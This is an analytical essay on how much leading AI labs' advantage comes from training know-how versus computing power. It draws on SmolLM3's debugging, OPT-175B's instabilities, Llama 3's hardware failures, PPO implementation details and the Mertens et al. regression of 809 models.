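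To estimate the mix of text in models' training data, Liu and colleagues had each model generate thousands of texts from an empty prompt and sorted them by type. Where they could check the real training data, its share of web-like text correlated at 0.92 with the share in the generated texts. So outsiders may be able to estimate the broad proportions of a company's training data even if it keeps them secret, although this method wouldn't reveal its filters or exact documents.

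### Which small experiments to believe

Most of the small runs that teams learn from are ablations, which change one thing at a time. Hugging Face's standard ablation trained a model with 1 billion parameters on 45 billion tokens, which took about a day and a half on eight GPUs. The team ran more than a hundred ablations of various sizes for SmolLM3. The ablations, debugging and a restart used 161,280 GPU-hours, compared with 276,480 for the main run. A rival who already knew all the answers could have saved more than a third of the total GPU-hours.

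If a change hurts a small model, the staff rule it out for the large one. If it helps, they test it for longer and at a size closer to the target before trusting it. They saw why when choosing an optimizer, the procedure that turns errors into parameter updates. At 1 billion parameters, two newer optimizers, Muon and AdEMAMix, reached a lower loss than the standard AdamW. At 3 billion, runs with the newer optimizers diverged more often, so the team went back to AdamW. They later found a fault in their code that may have caused the divergence, but they haven't confirmed it, so they don't know whether their published negative result holds.

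Results from small models seem to carry over to larger ones more easily in post-training. In Interconnects' *Managing frontier model training organizations (or teams)*, Nathan Lambert describes Tülu 3, a post-training recipe from the research institute Ai2. About 80% of the experiments used a model with 8 billion parameters, 19% used one with 70 billion, and only a handful used the 405-billion-parameter model. Lambert reports that results carried over extremely well. The difference is plausible because post-training starts from a model that already works.

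Two well-known scaling laws show that small experiments can mislead badly. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI concluded from runs of many sizes that a developer with more computing power should put most of the extra into a larger model. GPT-3 accordingly had 175 billion parameters but was trained on only 300 billion tokens. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind repeated the exercise, and their law implied that a model of GPT-3's size should have been trained on 3.7 trillion tokens, about twelve times as many.

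Porian and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, reproduced the 2020 result and found three causes of its disagreement with the 2022 law. The 2020 work ignored the arithmetic in the network's last layer, which is a large part of the total in a small model. Its warm-up, the period in which the learning rate climbs to its peak, was the same length for every run, which was too long for small models. Its optimizer settings also didn't suit every model size. With all three corrected, the result agreed closely with the 2022 law. Hoffmann and colleagues had suspected that the difference came from the way the learning rate falls during a run, but this turned out not to be essential.

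OpenAI's 2020 paper includes the length of the warm-up and the number of tokens per update, but readers had no sign that these details mattered. Collins calls this problem mismatched salience. The missing knowledge was very valuable because it affected how developers divided their largest budgets between parameters and data.

### Settings for a size nobody has tried

Some hyperparameters don't have to be set precisely. When Hugging Face's team tried four learning rates on the 1-billion-parameter model, 0.05 ruined the run almost at once and the model learned too slowly at 0.0001, but 0.0005 and 0.005 worked about equally well. The company's handbook also lists the peak learning rates of eight published models with 3 billion to a trillion parameters, all between 0.0002 and 0.00042. A newcomer who picks a value from that list probably won't be far wrong, though Llama 3 405B used a much lower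 one, 0.00008.

Theory helps with adjustments. Suppose the program averages the errors over B examples before each update. The random variation in that average shrinks in proportion to 1/B. The update multiplies the average by the learning rate η, so the variance of the update is proportional to

η² / B.

To keep this constant when the batch size B grows by a factor of k, the learning rate η has to grow by √k. With four times as many examples per update, the learning rate has to double. The rule is only a starting point, because AdamW keeps its own running averages, which can make the rule inaccurate.

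The best learning rate also depends on the length of the run, so a short test can point to the wrong one. In 100-billion-token tests of the 3-billion-parameter model, a rate of 0.0003 scored slightly better than 0.0002. The team chose 0.0002 anyway because they thought the higher rate was more likely to cause trouble over 11 trillion tokens. The handbook includes the number, but the team had to use their judgment to decide how much performance to give up for safety.

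Other papers give a training setting but not the reason for choosing it. DeepSeek used one schedule for lowering the learning rate in its first large language model, changed the proportions in its second version, and adopted a more elaborate curve in its third. Its reports on the second and third versions contain no experiments comparing the schedules. Outsiders can copy the curve exactly without knowing whether DeepSeek tested it carefully, borrowed it, or chose it on a hunch.

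### Splitting the model across thousands of chips

Llama 3 405B was too large for one chip, so Meta's engineers divided the work in four ways at once. They split individual matrices of parameters between chips (tensor parallelism), assigned different layers to different chips (pipeline parallelism), cut long texts into sections (context parallelism), and had groups of chips process different texts and combine their updates after every step (data parallelism). They kept tensor parallelism inside a single server because it needs the fastest connections, and let data parallelism span the whole network because it tolerates delay.

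*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* explains this layout in detail. Choosing how far to split in each direction took more work. The engineers wrote one program to estimate memory use and another to predict speed, but they still made corrections by hand, such as removing one layer each from the first and last groups of chips because those groups had extra work. By comparing the loss under different layouts, they also found several numerical errors that could have made training unstable.

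As a result, Meta's chips did useful model arithmetic at 38–43% of their peak speed. Hugging Face reached about 30% for SmolLM3 and estimates roughly 20–30% for DeepSeek-V3, which was trained on chips with slower connections. These models are too different for a fair comparison, but a team that gets 40% out of its chips has, in effect, a third more computing power than one that gets 30% out of the same chips.

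Problems at this stage often appear only at full scale. When the Solar Open team went from 16 servers to 60, throughput fell 22%, from 5,500 to 4,267 tokens per second, and they had to change how they divided the model to recover it. At one point the program took over eight hours to start because processes were blocking one another's access to the data. Correcting a mismatch between number formats made training 13.7% faster, and removing unnecessary padding gained another 14.5%. If the two gains multiply, these faults had reduced training speed by almost a quarter without stopping the program.

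Lablup also describes a storage bottleneck that appeared at about 60 servers but never in tests with two to four. Five companies shared responsibility for the cluster, and they found the cause by pooling their monitoring data. According to Lablup, none could have found it alone, because each could see only its own part of the system. Lablup sells software for running such clusters, so it has a reason to stress how hard this is, but it is believable that a group can have know-how that no single member has in full.

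### One fault from symptom to fix

SmolLM3's training run is the best-documented case of a fault that looked like normal training. The run had already gone wrong three times before anyone noticed the fault.

Within hours of the launch, throughput collapsed. The sharpest drops coincided with delays in reading from disk, and the engineers found that the shared storage system was moving parts of their 24-terabyte dataset elsewhere to save space. They copied the data onto every server's own disks. The drops continued and became sharper, but the engineers could reproduce them on any single server, which ruled out broken hardware. They then noticed that the drops shrank when they configured the program for a shorter run. The component that fed data to the chips was building an index that grew with the planned number of steps, so they replaced that component with the one they had used for their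 previous model, SmolLM2.

After that, the loss looked noisier. Someone remembered a similar problem from years earlier. The replacement component read long files from beginning to end, so a single bad file of code could fill a whole batch. The team reshuffled the data, which took about an hour, and relaunched.

For the next two days, the loss fell, test scores rose and the logs showed nothing unusual. But at around 1 trillion tokens, the team found that the model was scoring worse than SmolLM2 had at the same point in its training, even though the new model had better data and 3 billion parameters to SmolLM2's 1.7 billion.

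The engineers had tested their changes to the network design and the data in ablations, so they suspected the training software. The old model fitted on one chip, but the new one had to be split across two using tensor parallelism. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model with the new design twice, once with the split and once without. The split version consistently had a higher loss.

The team found the cause by comparing the parameters of the two versions. A network starts from random numbers, which a program generates from a number called a seed, and the same seed always gives the same sequence. Both chips were using the same seed, so the two halves of the split matrices started out correlated when they should have been independent. The team fixed this with a couple of lines of code that added each chip's position in its group to the seed. They checked that split and unsplit models now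 matched, then restarted from the beginning, giving up about 9% of the planned training. They had found and fixed the fault within a day of noticing the gap in performance.

The team's ablations at 3 billion parameters had contained the same fault, but the results had seemed reasonable. A comparison with SmolLM2, whose intermediate versions the team had kept, revealed the fault. Like the Glasgow physicists with their sapphire, the team needed to know how good the result should be. A first-time team would probably have finished the run and concluded that its recipe was mediocre.

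The case also complicates the argument that copying code passes on knowledge a team doesn't realize it has, because copying passes on unnoticed mistakes too. Before the fix, anyone who reused this program with the same kind of split would have reproduced the fault.

### Sudden rises in the loss

OPT-175B's training was much less stable. Its team kept close to GPT-3's published design and settings to reduce the risk of instability, but the loss still diverged repeatedly. They usually responded by going back to a saved copy of the model, called a checkpoint, lowering the learning rate and continuing.

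Choosing which checkpoint to restart from took skill. OPT-175B stored its parameters as 16-bit numbers, which round very small values to zero, so the training program multiplied the loss by a scaling factor to keep the values large enough. Zhang and colleagues noticed that when the loss diverged, this factor tended to crash to zero and the signals in the network's last layer tended to surge. They learned to restart from checkpoints where the factor was still at least 1 and after which the signals would settle down.

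The team also tried other fixes during the run. Early on, they lowered the cap on the size of each update from 1.0 to 0.3, which helped. They switched to a simpler optimizer, saw progress stall, and switched back. Resetting the scaling factor sometimes rescued the run. A newer version of the training software also reduced the problem. The paper includes a graph of the learning rate the team actually used, which is jagged because of unplanned changes.

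All this takes up a few paragraphs in the paper. The logbook is 114 pages long and records months of round-the-clock work by nine people, according to a forum post titled *Facebook Research's Metaseq Lab Notebook*. Meta AI explained in *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B* that it was releasing the full logbook so that others could build on the work more easily. The comparison gives a rough idea of how much a typical paper omits and how much a team can write down if it wants to.

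Meta's training had become more stable by 2024. Llama 3 was more than twice the size of OPT-175B, yet its engineers saw few spikes in the loss and never had to step in to correct a divergence. They used small batches early in training for stability and larger ones later for efficiency, and the report gives the settings. Hugging Face's staff still write that nobody fully understands training instabilities, which become more common in larger models.

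### Failed hardware

Meta recorded 466 interruptions in 54 days of training Llama 3 405B. Of these, 47 were planned interruptions started by staff or maintenance software. The other 419 were unexpected, about one every three hours.

| Cause of unexpected interruption | Number | Share of 419 |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty GPU | 148 | 35% |
| GPU main memory | 72 | 17% |
| Software bug | 54 | 13% |
| Network switch or cable | 35 | 8% |
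| Unplanned server maintenance | 32 | 8% |
| Other GPU problems, including wrong results without an error | 48 | 11% |
| Everything else | 30 | 7% |

The shares are calculated from the counts, which add up to 419. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* gives 30.1% for faulty GPUs, which doesn't match its count of 148.

The chips were not especially unreliable. Meta ran 16,384 of them for 54 days and had roughly one interruption for every 2,100 days of chip time. At that rate, a university group with eight chips would have one about every nine months. Its members could complete a doctorate without learning much about recovering from failures, while an engineer on Meta's cluster would see several in a working day. This is one reason the experience that thousands of people have with small models doesn't fully prepare them to train large ones.

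Meta had the same problem with OPT-175B, but with less automation. Hardware failures caused at least 35 manual restarts, and Zhang and colleagues estimated that there were over 70 automatic ones. They replaced more than 100 servers in two months. *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024) reports that Meta recorded over 40 interruptions from hardware and other causes in one two-week period. Lockwood, in *OPT-175B*, estimates that the system spent only 52–59% of the elapsed time on useful training. For Llama 3 the figure was above 90%, and people had to intervene significantly only three times. By then Meta had software that handled most failures. The software codified work that engineers had once done themselves, but it helps outsiders only if they can get it or build an equivalent.

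Keeping spare servers ready has already become routine elsewhere. *LLM360 K2* (2025) reports that the developers of K2, an open model trained on 480 GPUs, had hardware trouble almost every week and kept four spare servers for their 60. Solar Open's cluster had three spares for 60. Hugging Face kept one for 48, with the training data already loaded, after finding that copying the data to a replacement took an hour and a half.

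Failures without an error message are harder to handle. In silent data corruption, a chip produces a wrong number and keeps running. Meta blamed it for six of the interruptions, and Google estimated that it happened every week or two while training Gemini, according to *LLM-PRISM* (2026). ByteDance's monitoring system found 38,236 failures with a clear signal and 5,948 without one over three months on 9,600 GPUs. According to *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026), it catches those without a clear signal by checking for fivefold jumps in the loss or in the size of the updates. A jump in the loss can therefore mean a bad batch of data, too high a learning rate or a broken chip, and somebody has to decide which to investigate first.

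A slow machine can delay training as much as a failed one, because all the others wait for it at every step. Solar Open's operators had no tool that measured each server's speed during training. They found slow servers by noticing that one session ran slower than another, and excluded some as a precaution. Three of the 63 servers accounted for over half of all exclusions. Lablup also searched 751 measurements for early signs of GPU failure and found none that worked consistently across different kinds of failure. Its automatic restarts succeeded in 4 of 12 cases, compared with one in eight for manual recovery. The sample is very small, but the low success rates suggest that recovery on new hardware is still far from routine.

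### Reinforcement learning

The clearest controlled evidence that unreported details matter comes from reinforcement learning. In 2017, OpenAI published an algorithm called PPO (proximal policy optimization), which limits how far each update can move a model's behaviour and appeared to outperform an older method called TRPO. In *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) pointed out that PPO's code also contained extras that papers treated as secondary or left out, such as rescaling the rewards, choosing the starting parameters in a particular way and lowering the learning rate during the run. They trained simulated robots using both PPO and TRPO, with and without the extras, and found that the extras accounted for most of PPO's advantage.

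In *The 37 Implementation Details of Proximal Policy Optimization*, Huang and colleagues (2022) listed every such detail they could find in OpenAI's public code. Thirteen apply to any use of the algorithm, and the other 24 to particular kinds of task or network. Anyone could read these details in the code, so they were neither secret nor tacit. But a researcher who worked from the original paper alone would have built something that performed worse, and might have blamed the algorithm.

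Both studies used small networks that played games or controlled simulated bodies, so the effect may be larger or smaller in language models. The accounts of large runs don't settle this, because OPT-175B's team did only pretraining and Meta used a simpler method for Llama 3 that learns directly from pairs of better and worse answers. Hugging Face's staff do report similar trouble with language models, and describe PPO and a newer variant, GRPO, as notoriously hard to implement correctly. A tiny mistake in scaling the rewards, or in the penalty for drifting too far from the original model, can waste days. They recommend using an existing software library, which lets a newcomer benefit from other people's corrections without knowing what they were.

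Some post-training faults don't show up in test scores. An early version of SmolLM3 did acceptably on the team's tests but ignored requests to talk like a pirate. A bug had deleted the instructions that set the model's role from every training example, and fixing it left the test scores unchanged. On an earlier project, a dataset that looked excellent on paper produced a model that answered "How are you?" with equations. The handbook's advice is to always talk to the model, even if its scores look fine. That is easy to write down, but it is harder to explain what to ask and which odd answers deserve a day of investigation. People probably learn that mainly by talking to a lot of half-trained models.

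### How teams choose what to try

Hugging Face's staff think successful teams stand out mainly because they iterate quickly. They say a team that trains a model every quarter improves much faster than one that trains a model every year. They also think two or three people with enough computing power could pretrain a model like Llama 3 today. That seems possible if the code, the data and a working cluster already exist, but the count excludes everyone who built them.

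Lambert likewise thinks the core training team should stay small, even as the company grows. Many people can collect data or build tests in parallel, but only a few can decide which changes go into the next large run, and those decisions depend on one another. He recommends passing results up from the experiments to the managers. In his account, projects fail when directors impose a technical choice that the experiments don't support, or when staff fight to get their own contribution into the final model. He also says companies covet skill in managing "yolo runs", in which a team changes many things at once without testing each one.

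The Tülu 3 project shows how much trial and error it can take to produce a released model. The team worked from mid-July to late November 2024, kept between 100 and 600 GPUs in use and evaluated about a thousand checkpoints, including some from competitors. Lambert estimates that two to four engineers could now apply the approach, and that advancing the state of the art takes about ten times the resources of repeating well-documented work. If that is even roughly right, most of the resources spent on a new method go into finding out what doesn't work, and a good write-up can save others most of that work.

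His account of team culture is harder to assess. It relies partly on off-the-record conversations with leaders of frontier laboratories. He also infers from a steady flow of good models that a company has a healthy culture, so his method could hardly identify a successful company as badly organised. Although his subject is how to manage people, he insists that computing power remains the largest factor in success.

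### Tacit, secret or merely unwritten

| Example | Kind of knowledge | What an outsider would need |
|---|---|---|
| A leading company's exact data mix | Secret | A leak, or an employee who has seen it |
| The warm-up and other settings behind the 2020 scaling law | Published, but nobody knew they mattered | A controlled experiment |
| PPO's extra details | Unwritten in the paper but present in the code | The code and the patience to read it |
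| SmolLM3's repeated seed | Unrecognized until someone found it | The handbook or the corrected code |
| The reasons for DeepSeek's learning-rate schedules | Secret or merely unwritten | DeepSeek's internal experiments, if they exist |
| Where to restart OPT-175B | Judgement that the team partly turned into a rule | The paper, the logbook and probably some practice |
| Which of Solar Open's servers were slow | Operators' judgement | Experience, or better instruments |
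| Which experiments to run, and when to stop | Mostly tacit | Practice, preferably beside someone who does it well |

In most of the well-documented examples, the knowledge had simply not been written down. Once somebody had identified the fault or the crucial setting, they could pass it on in a few sentences or lines of code. This fits the view that deep learning is easier to codify than laser building. But the examples come from people who chose to publish and could explain what they had done, so they can't show how much nobody could explain. The evidence for tacit skill is mostly testimony from experienced people who say that judgement matters. Like the weapons designers who said the same, they have an interest in saying so. The SmolLM3 case gives their claim some support, because memory of an old bug and a sense of how good the scores should have been both shortened the search for the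 fault.

Know-how also goes out of date. OPT-175B's trick of watching the scaling factor has lost most of its value, because most developers now train with a 16-bit format that covers a wider range of values and rarely needs such a factor. Each generation of hardware also brings faults that nobody has described yet. The Solar Open team ran into failures on new B200 chips because an important piece of software didn't yet support the version of Nvidia's tools the team needed. The companies that get new chips first, and in the largest numbers, are usually the first to learn how to deal with such faults.

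## How much of the leaders' advantage comes from know-how rather than computing power?

Larger training runs account for most of the improvement in the best language models between 2023 and early 2025. It is harder to say how much of one company's lead over its rivals comes from computing power, because a company that can afford a larger final run can also afford more experiments, and its staff learn from them what works. The most thorough attempt to separate the effects of know-how and compute found that companies' own methods matter, though usually less than compute. But its data are weakest for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, the companies for which the answer would be most useful.

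### Looking for a secret sauce

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, compared 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They took each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects, corrected it for guessing, and fitted the equation

ln(y / (1 − y)) = a + b × log₁₀(C) + period + developer + residual.

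Here y is the score as a fraction and C is the training compute, calculated as 6 × N × D. The left-hand side is the log-odds of the score, which is zero at 50% and has no upper limit. Release dates are divided into three periods, and the period term is the same for all models released in the same period, so it captures progress that the whole field shared. The developer term is the same for all models from one company and measures how much better they score than models from small developers with the same compute and release period. The residual is the part of each model's log-odds that the other terms don't explain.

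Mertens and colleagues estimated b at 0.79, so ten times as much compute adds 0.79 to the log-odds and lifts a score of 30% to about 49%. Microsoft's developer term of 1.41 lifts the same score to about 64%. A small developer would need roughly 60 times as much compute (10^(1.41/0.79)) to match that gain. DeepSeek's advantage is equivalent to 2.3 times as much compute and lifts a score of 30% only to 36%.

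| Developer | Estimated compute factor | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 61 | 41–92 |
| Microsoft | 60.5 | 37–99 |
| 01.AI | 23 | 9–57 |
| xAI | 13 | 0.2–950 |
| OpenAI | 10 | 0.2–550 |
| Anthropic | 9 | 0.2–380 |
| Alibaba (Qwen) | 7 | 2–22 |
| Google | 6 | 2–19 |
| Meta | 5 | 1–23 |
| DeepSeek | 2.3 | 0.6–8 |

The ranges come from the published standard errors and don't include the uncertainty in b. For OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, they are so wide that these companies could be far more efficient than small developers or several times less efficient. Microsoft ranks near the top, although Epoch considers its laboratory much less advanced than Google's or Meta's. A high factor evidently doesn't mean a company can build the most capable models.

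Mertens and colleagues compared the importance of the terms with a Shapley decomposition, which adds the terms to the equation in every possible order and averages how much each one improves the fit. Across all 809 models, compute explains 32% of the variation in scores, the developer explains about 18%, and nearly half remains unexplained. Among the 122 models from the ten major developers, compute explains 45% and the developer about 14%. When they split those 122 models at the median training compute, the developer's share reached 34% in one half. Models within each half differ less in compute, so other factors can account for a larger share of the variation.

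The period term implies that the whole field became 7.5 times as efficient between early 2023 and late 2024. Even after allowing for developer and release period, a model at the 90th percentile among the major developers got 41 times as much from its compute as one at the 10th. If a company's know-how multiplied its compute by a fixed amount, its models should vary much less. Some of the spread probably comes from errors in the compute figures, and some from models built for other purposes, but good and bad decisions within a single company could also explain much of it.

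### What lifted the best models

The study's headline finding, that compute explains 80–90% of performance at the frontier, comes from a separate calculation. Mertens and colleagues took the best model in their earliest period, Meta's Llama 2 70B, and the best in their latest, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, and calculated how much each term of the equation contributed to each model's score. Compute accounted for 77% of Llama 2's score and 88% of GPT-4.5's.

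These percentages depend on the starting amount of compute. The published coefficients reproduce both figures if that amount is about 10¹⁸ FLOP. Starting at 10²² FLOP, which is still small for a 2023 language model, would give about 52% and 81%.

The change from Llama 2 to GPT-4.5 doesn't depend on a starting point. The score rose from 30.2% to 84.6%, or by 2.5 in log-odds. Compute grew about 5,000-fold, which by this estimate added 2.9, more than the whole improvement. Shared progress added 0.7, and the difference between the two developers added 0.3. The residual subtracted 1.3, because GPT-4.5 did worse for its compute, relative to OpenAI's other models, than Llama 2 did relative to Meta's.

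This result is less certain than it looks, because extra compute seems to help large models less. When Mertens and colleagues fitted the equation to the larger half of the major developers' models, a tenfold increase in compute added only 0.47 to the log-odds. At that rate, compute would explain about 1.7 of the 2.5. But errors in the compute figures would lower the estimated slope, so 0.47 may be too low. In either case, the comparison is between models released more than a year apart, so it doesn't directly measure a leader's advantage over rivals at the same date.

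### Doubtful compute figures

OpenAI didn't publish the size of GPT-4.5, so Mertens and colleagues relied on an unofficial estimate from the website LifeArchitect.ai, which implies about 10^27.6 FLOP. Spending data offer a way to test it. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, convert FLOP into dollars with the formula

cost = FLOP / (chip speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour.

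They estimate that OpenAI spent about $500 million on final training runs in 2024, including GPT-4.5. At their chip speed of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, the 10^27.6 FLOP estimated for GPT-4.5 would cost $4.8 billion, even with 35% utilisation and a price of $1.50 per chip-hour, the values in their main ranges that give the lowest cost. The FLOP estimate is therefore probably at least ten times too high. Lowering it tenfold would reduce the contribution of compute from 2.9 to about 2.1, which is still most of the improvement.

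DeepSeek's low factor isn't credible either. Mertens and colleagues put its V3 model at 10^25.8 FLOP. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives 4 × 10²⁴ for R1, the reasoning model that DeepSeek built on V3, which is about sixteen times less. The likely cause is that Mertens and colleagues counted all of V3's parameters, although the model uses only 37 billion of them for each token. If the compute of every DeepSeek model in the sample were overestimated by the same proportion, the company's corrected factor would be about 37, behind only Nvidia's and Microsoft's. The true correction is smaller, because some of DeepSeek's older models use all their parameters, but the study is not good evidence that DeepSeek trains models inefficiently.

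Mertens and colleagues also repeated the analysis without the unofficial estimates and report that compute still dominated. DeepSeek V3 then replaced GPT-4.5 as the best model, so this check relies on the doubtful figure for V3. The check's published breakdown is also inconsistent, because the contributions sum to 1.2 while the stated total is 2.5 and the scores imply 1.8.

The sample is also less varied than one would expect from 809 models. For 770 of the entries, Mertens and colleagues used the token counts of just 211 base models, which means many entries are modified versions of the same model.

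### Is the developer term really know-how?

Mertens and colleagues define a company's "secret sauce" broadly, to include its datasets, its fine-tuning methods, its engineering and the larger models it uses to train smaller ones. Some of these are assets rather than knowledge, so a rival could understand exactly how a company trained its model and still lack the data.

When a small model is trained with the help of a larger "teacher" model, it can appear to need remarkably little compute. Early in the sample, the smallest model from a major developer to score at least 15% was Google's Flan-UL2, with 10^23.1 FLOP. By the end, Nvidia's Minitron 4B scored slightly higher with a fiftieth of the compute. Mertens and colleagues attribute the gain about equally to shared progress and to companies' own methods. But Nvidia made Minitron by cutting down a larger model it had already trained, and Minitron's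 compute figure seems to leave out the compute used to train that model. When Mertens and colleagues included small developers, the compute needed to reach 15% fell about 8,000-fold in little more than two years. Better training skill alone is unlikely to explain such a large drop.

Developers may also train their models to do well on particular tests. On MATH Level 5, a set of hard mathematics problems, the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles grows from 41-fold to 186-fold, and the shared gain from 7.5-fold to 11-fold. Mertens and colleagues suggest that some developers had concentrated on mathematics. The resulting skill in mathematics is real, but it may not carry over to other tasks.

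Mertens and colleagues exclude ten reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, because they lack data on the compute these models use to do so. They report that including them makes progress at the frontier appear less dependent on training compute, though compute remains the largest factor. The sample also ends in March 2025, so it omits the reasoning models released since. If developers differ more in reinforcement learning than in pretraining, know-how may matter more now than these estimates suggest.

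### The cost of finding out

The equation counts only the compute used to train the model itself. Denain and Wu compared what MiniMax, Z.ai and OpenAI spent on final training runs with all their spending on computing power for research and development. MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed their totals when they listed their shares in Hong Kong, and the OpenAI figures are estimates.

| Developer | Period | R&D compute spending | Share spent on final training runs |
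|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024–June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax | October 2024–September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |

The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data, basic research and models the companies never released. These are shares of spending. Experiments usually use chips less fully than a final training run does, so the gap would be smaller if measured in arithmetic operations. MiniMax's share is especially uncertain because much of it comes from one video model, whose training could have cost from $5 million to $51 million. Without that model's family, the share falls to about 12%.

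Even so, the figures change what it means to say that compute matters more than know-how, because much of a leader's know-how comes from using compute. For every dollar OpenAI spent on final runs, it spent roughly nine on finding out what to do or on preparing for later models. A rival who already had the results could skip much of that spending. In Mertens and colleagues' equation, the benefit of this work is attributed to the developer if some companies experiment more than the size of their final runs suggests, and to compute if large experiment budgets and large final runs go together, as they usually do.

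Denain and Wu reasoned that followers should spend a larger share of their computing budget on final training runs than leaders do, because followers can learn from leaders what works. MiniMax fits this prediction, at least when its video models are included, but Z.ai doesn't. SmolLM3, which was built largely with known methods, fits it well, since its final run took 63% of the GPU-hours. Four cases are too few to show whether the prediction holds in general, and the companies differ in many other ways.

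Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated how easily AI companies can substitute skilled researchers for compute, based on how the companies divided their spending between the two as relative prices changed. Their measure, the elasticity of substitution, is well above 1 when a company can easily replace one input with the other and zero when it needs the two in fixed proportions. When they counted all research compute equally, the estimate was 2.58, which implies that researchers could largely replace chips. When they instead counted the number of near-frontier experiments the compute could support, the estimate fell to −0.10, which is indistinguishable from zero and implies that more researchers would be of little use without more experiments.

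The answer therefore depends on whether useful experiments have to be nearly as large as the leading models. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) calls the results inconclusive because nobody knows whether experiments must grow along with final training runs. It proposes that companies give teams randomly chosen numbers of researchers and amounts of compute. An easier option is to ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice as many researchers or twice as much compute.

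### Do better methods need bigger computers?

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) found that the value of the most important improvements depends on scale, which means small experiments are not enough to judge them. An earlier study estimated that better methods reduced the compute needed for a given performance 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues tested many of those methods on small models and could account for less than a tenfold reduction.

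They then trained two kinds of network at several sizes. One was the Transformer, the design behind almost all current language models, and the other was the LSTM, which developers commonly used before it. The Transformer's advantage grew with scale. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, it was 6.3-fold at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26-fold at 3 × 10¹⁶. Gundlach and colleagues extended the curves to the compute of 2023 and arrived at a total gain of 3,360-fold:

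352 × 3.7 × 2.6 ≈ 3,360.

Replacing the LSTM with the Transformer produced a 352-fold gain, and replacing the 2020 scaling law with the 2022 one produced a 3.7-fold gain. Both gains depend on scale, and together they make up 88% of the total when measured in logarithms. All the other changes included in the total produced a combined 2.6-fold gain.

The direction of this result is more believable than its size. The largest network in the scaling experiments had 29 million parameters, and Epoch AI notes that the curves extend about five orders of magnitude beyond the data. Better settings for the LSTM could also shrink the gap. The conference listing of *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* gives a total of 6,930-fold, about twice the current figure. Mertens and colleagues looked for a similar effect in their own data and found that the benefit of compute had risen over time, but the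 increase was not statistically significant.

Gundlach and colleagues conclude that larger developers gain more from new methods. This is true relative to the old methods, but it doesn't mean that the Transformer widened the gap in usable compute between developers. Between the two measured points, the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew about 2.6-fold for each tenfold increase in compute. Two laboratories whose budgets differ tenfold would therefore be about 26-fold apart if their compute were measured by how much an LSTM would need to match their results. But both use Transformers, so their usable compute still differs tenfold.

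Scale matters more for discovering improvements, because small training runs can mislead. Josephson's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* found that the improvements most valuable at scale take the most compute to find and test. According to Epoch AI, Alex Paino, who helped pretrain GPT-4.5, described many ideas that looked good in small models but failed in large ones.

Better data may have contributed more to progress than better training recipes. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, trained small models on combinations of public recipes and public datasets from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12.0 times as efficient, while better recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. Together they gave about a 15-fold gain, well below the 44-fold gain expected from multiplying the two. Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, makes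 the same argument for the field as a whole, though he thinks new algorithms have recently begun to contribute more.

This is encouraging for smaller laboratories, because anyone can download the datasets and a small team can test a filter. But Patel and Han used no more than 10¹⁹ FLOP per run, and they expect careful selection to matter less in large models, which have the capacity to absorb mediocre text. They also think the main value of better recipes was to make large runs possible. Efficiency measurements on small models can't capture that contribution, which is close to the kind of know-how that engineers on large runs describe.

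### Can judgement make up for a tenfold gap?

Anthropic reportedly spent $4.1 billion on training models in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Company spending breakdown*. That is more than eleven times what MiniMax and Z.ai together spent on R&D compute in the roughly comparable periods above. In April 2026, Epoch AI concluded that a developer probably could not overcome such a gap by using its compute better. The argument depends on who benefits from better methods, since a method that helps both sides equally leaves a tenfold gap unchanged.

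A poorer laboratory might invent better methods faster than the leaders, but the leaders can run more experiments and pay more for talent. Epoch estimates that junior researchers earn about $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000–200,000 at DeepSeek. Copying the leaders' methods saves money, but the leaders can copy too, and MiniMax and Z.ai still spend most of their R&D compute on work other than final training runs. Training on the outputs of the leaders' models does favour followers, and Epoch guesses that it narrows the gap severalfold without closing it.

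Epoch's historical evidence is weaker. Epoch observes that OpenAI and Google, which had plenty of compute, developed modern language models, scaling laws and reasoning models. But both companies also had money and excellent researchers, and Epoch concedes that the inventions may not have needed much compute.

People who put more weight on research judgement can point to DeepSeek. Its staff devised the reinforcement learning method GRPO and multi-head latent attention, which reduces the memory a model needs to keep track of earlier text. On some tests, DeepSeek's R1 came close to OpenAI's o1 within months, with about a tenth of the training compute, although Epoch calls its estimate of o1's compute a speculative guess. A shortage of chips may even encourage good research, because a small laboratory has to look for ways to save compute, while a leader risks far more money when it tries an unproven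 idea in a large run. Plenty of compute also doesn't guarantee an efficient model. Epoch thinks xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4 were probably inefficient for their size.

These examples are good evidence that judgement can decide the ranking among companies with similar budgets, and that it can keep a poorer company close behind. None of them shows a developer overtaking the leaders with a tenth of their compute. DeepSeek built R1 after OpenAI had shown that reasoning models worked, and it may also have learned from the outputs of other companies' models.

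How far behind a poorer developer would fall depends partly on how quickly everyone's methods improve. Most of the estimates Epoch AI collected put the yearly gain in compute efficiency between 3-fold and 20-fold, but they are very uncertain. One estimate of 20-fold has an 80% range of 2 to 200. The author's own guess is 10-fold, with a range of 2 to 50. Mertens and colleagues' shared gain of 7.5-fold equals about 3.4-fold a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* warns that even estimates that agree may measure different things, such as the cost of training a model and the cost of running it.

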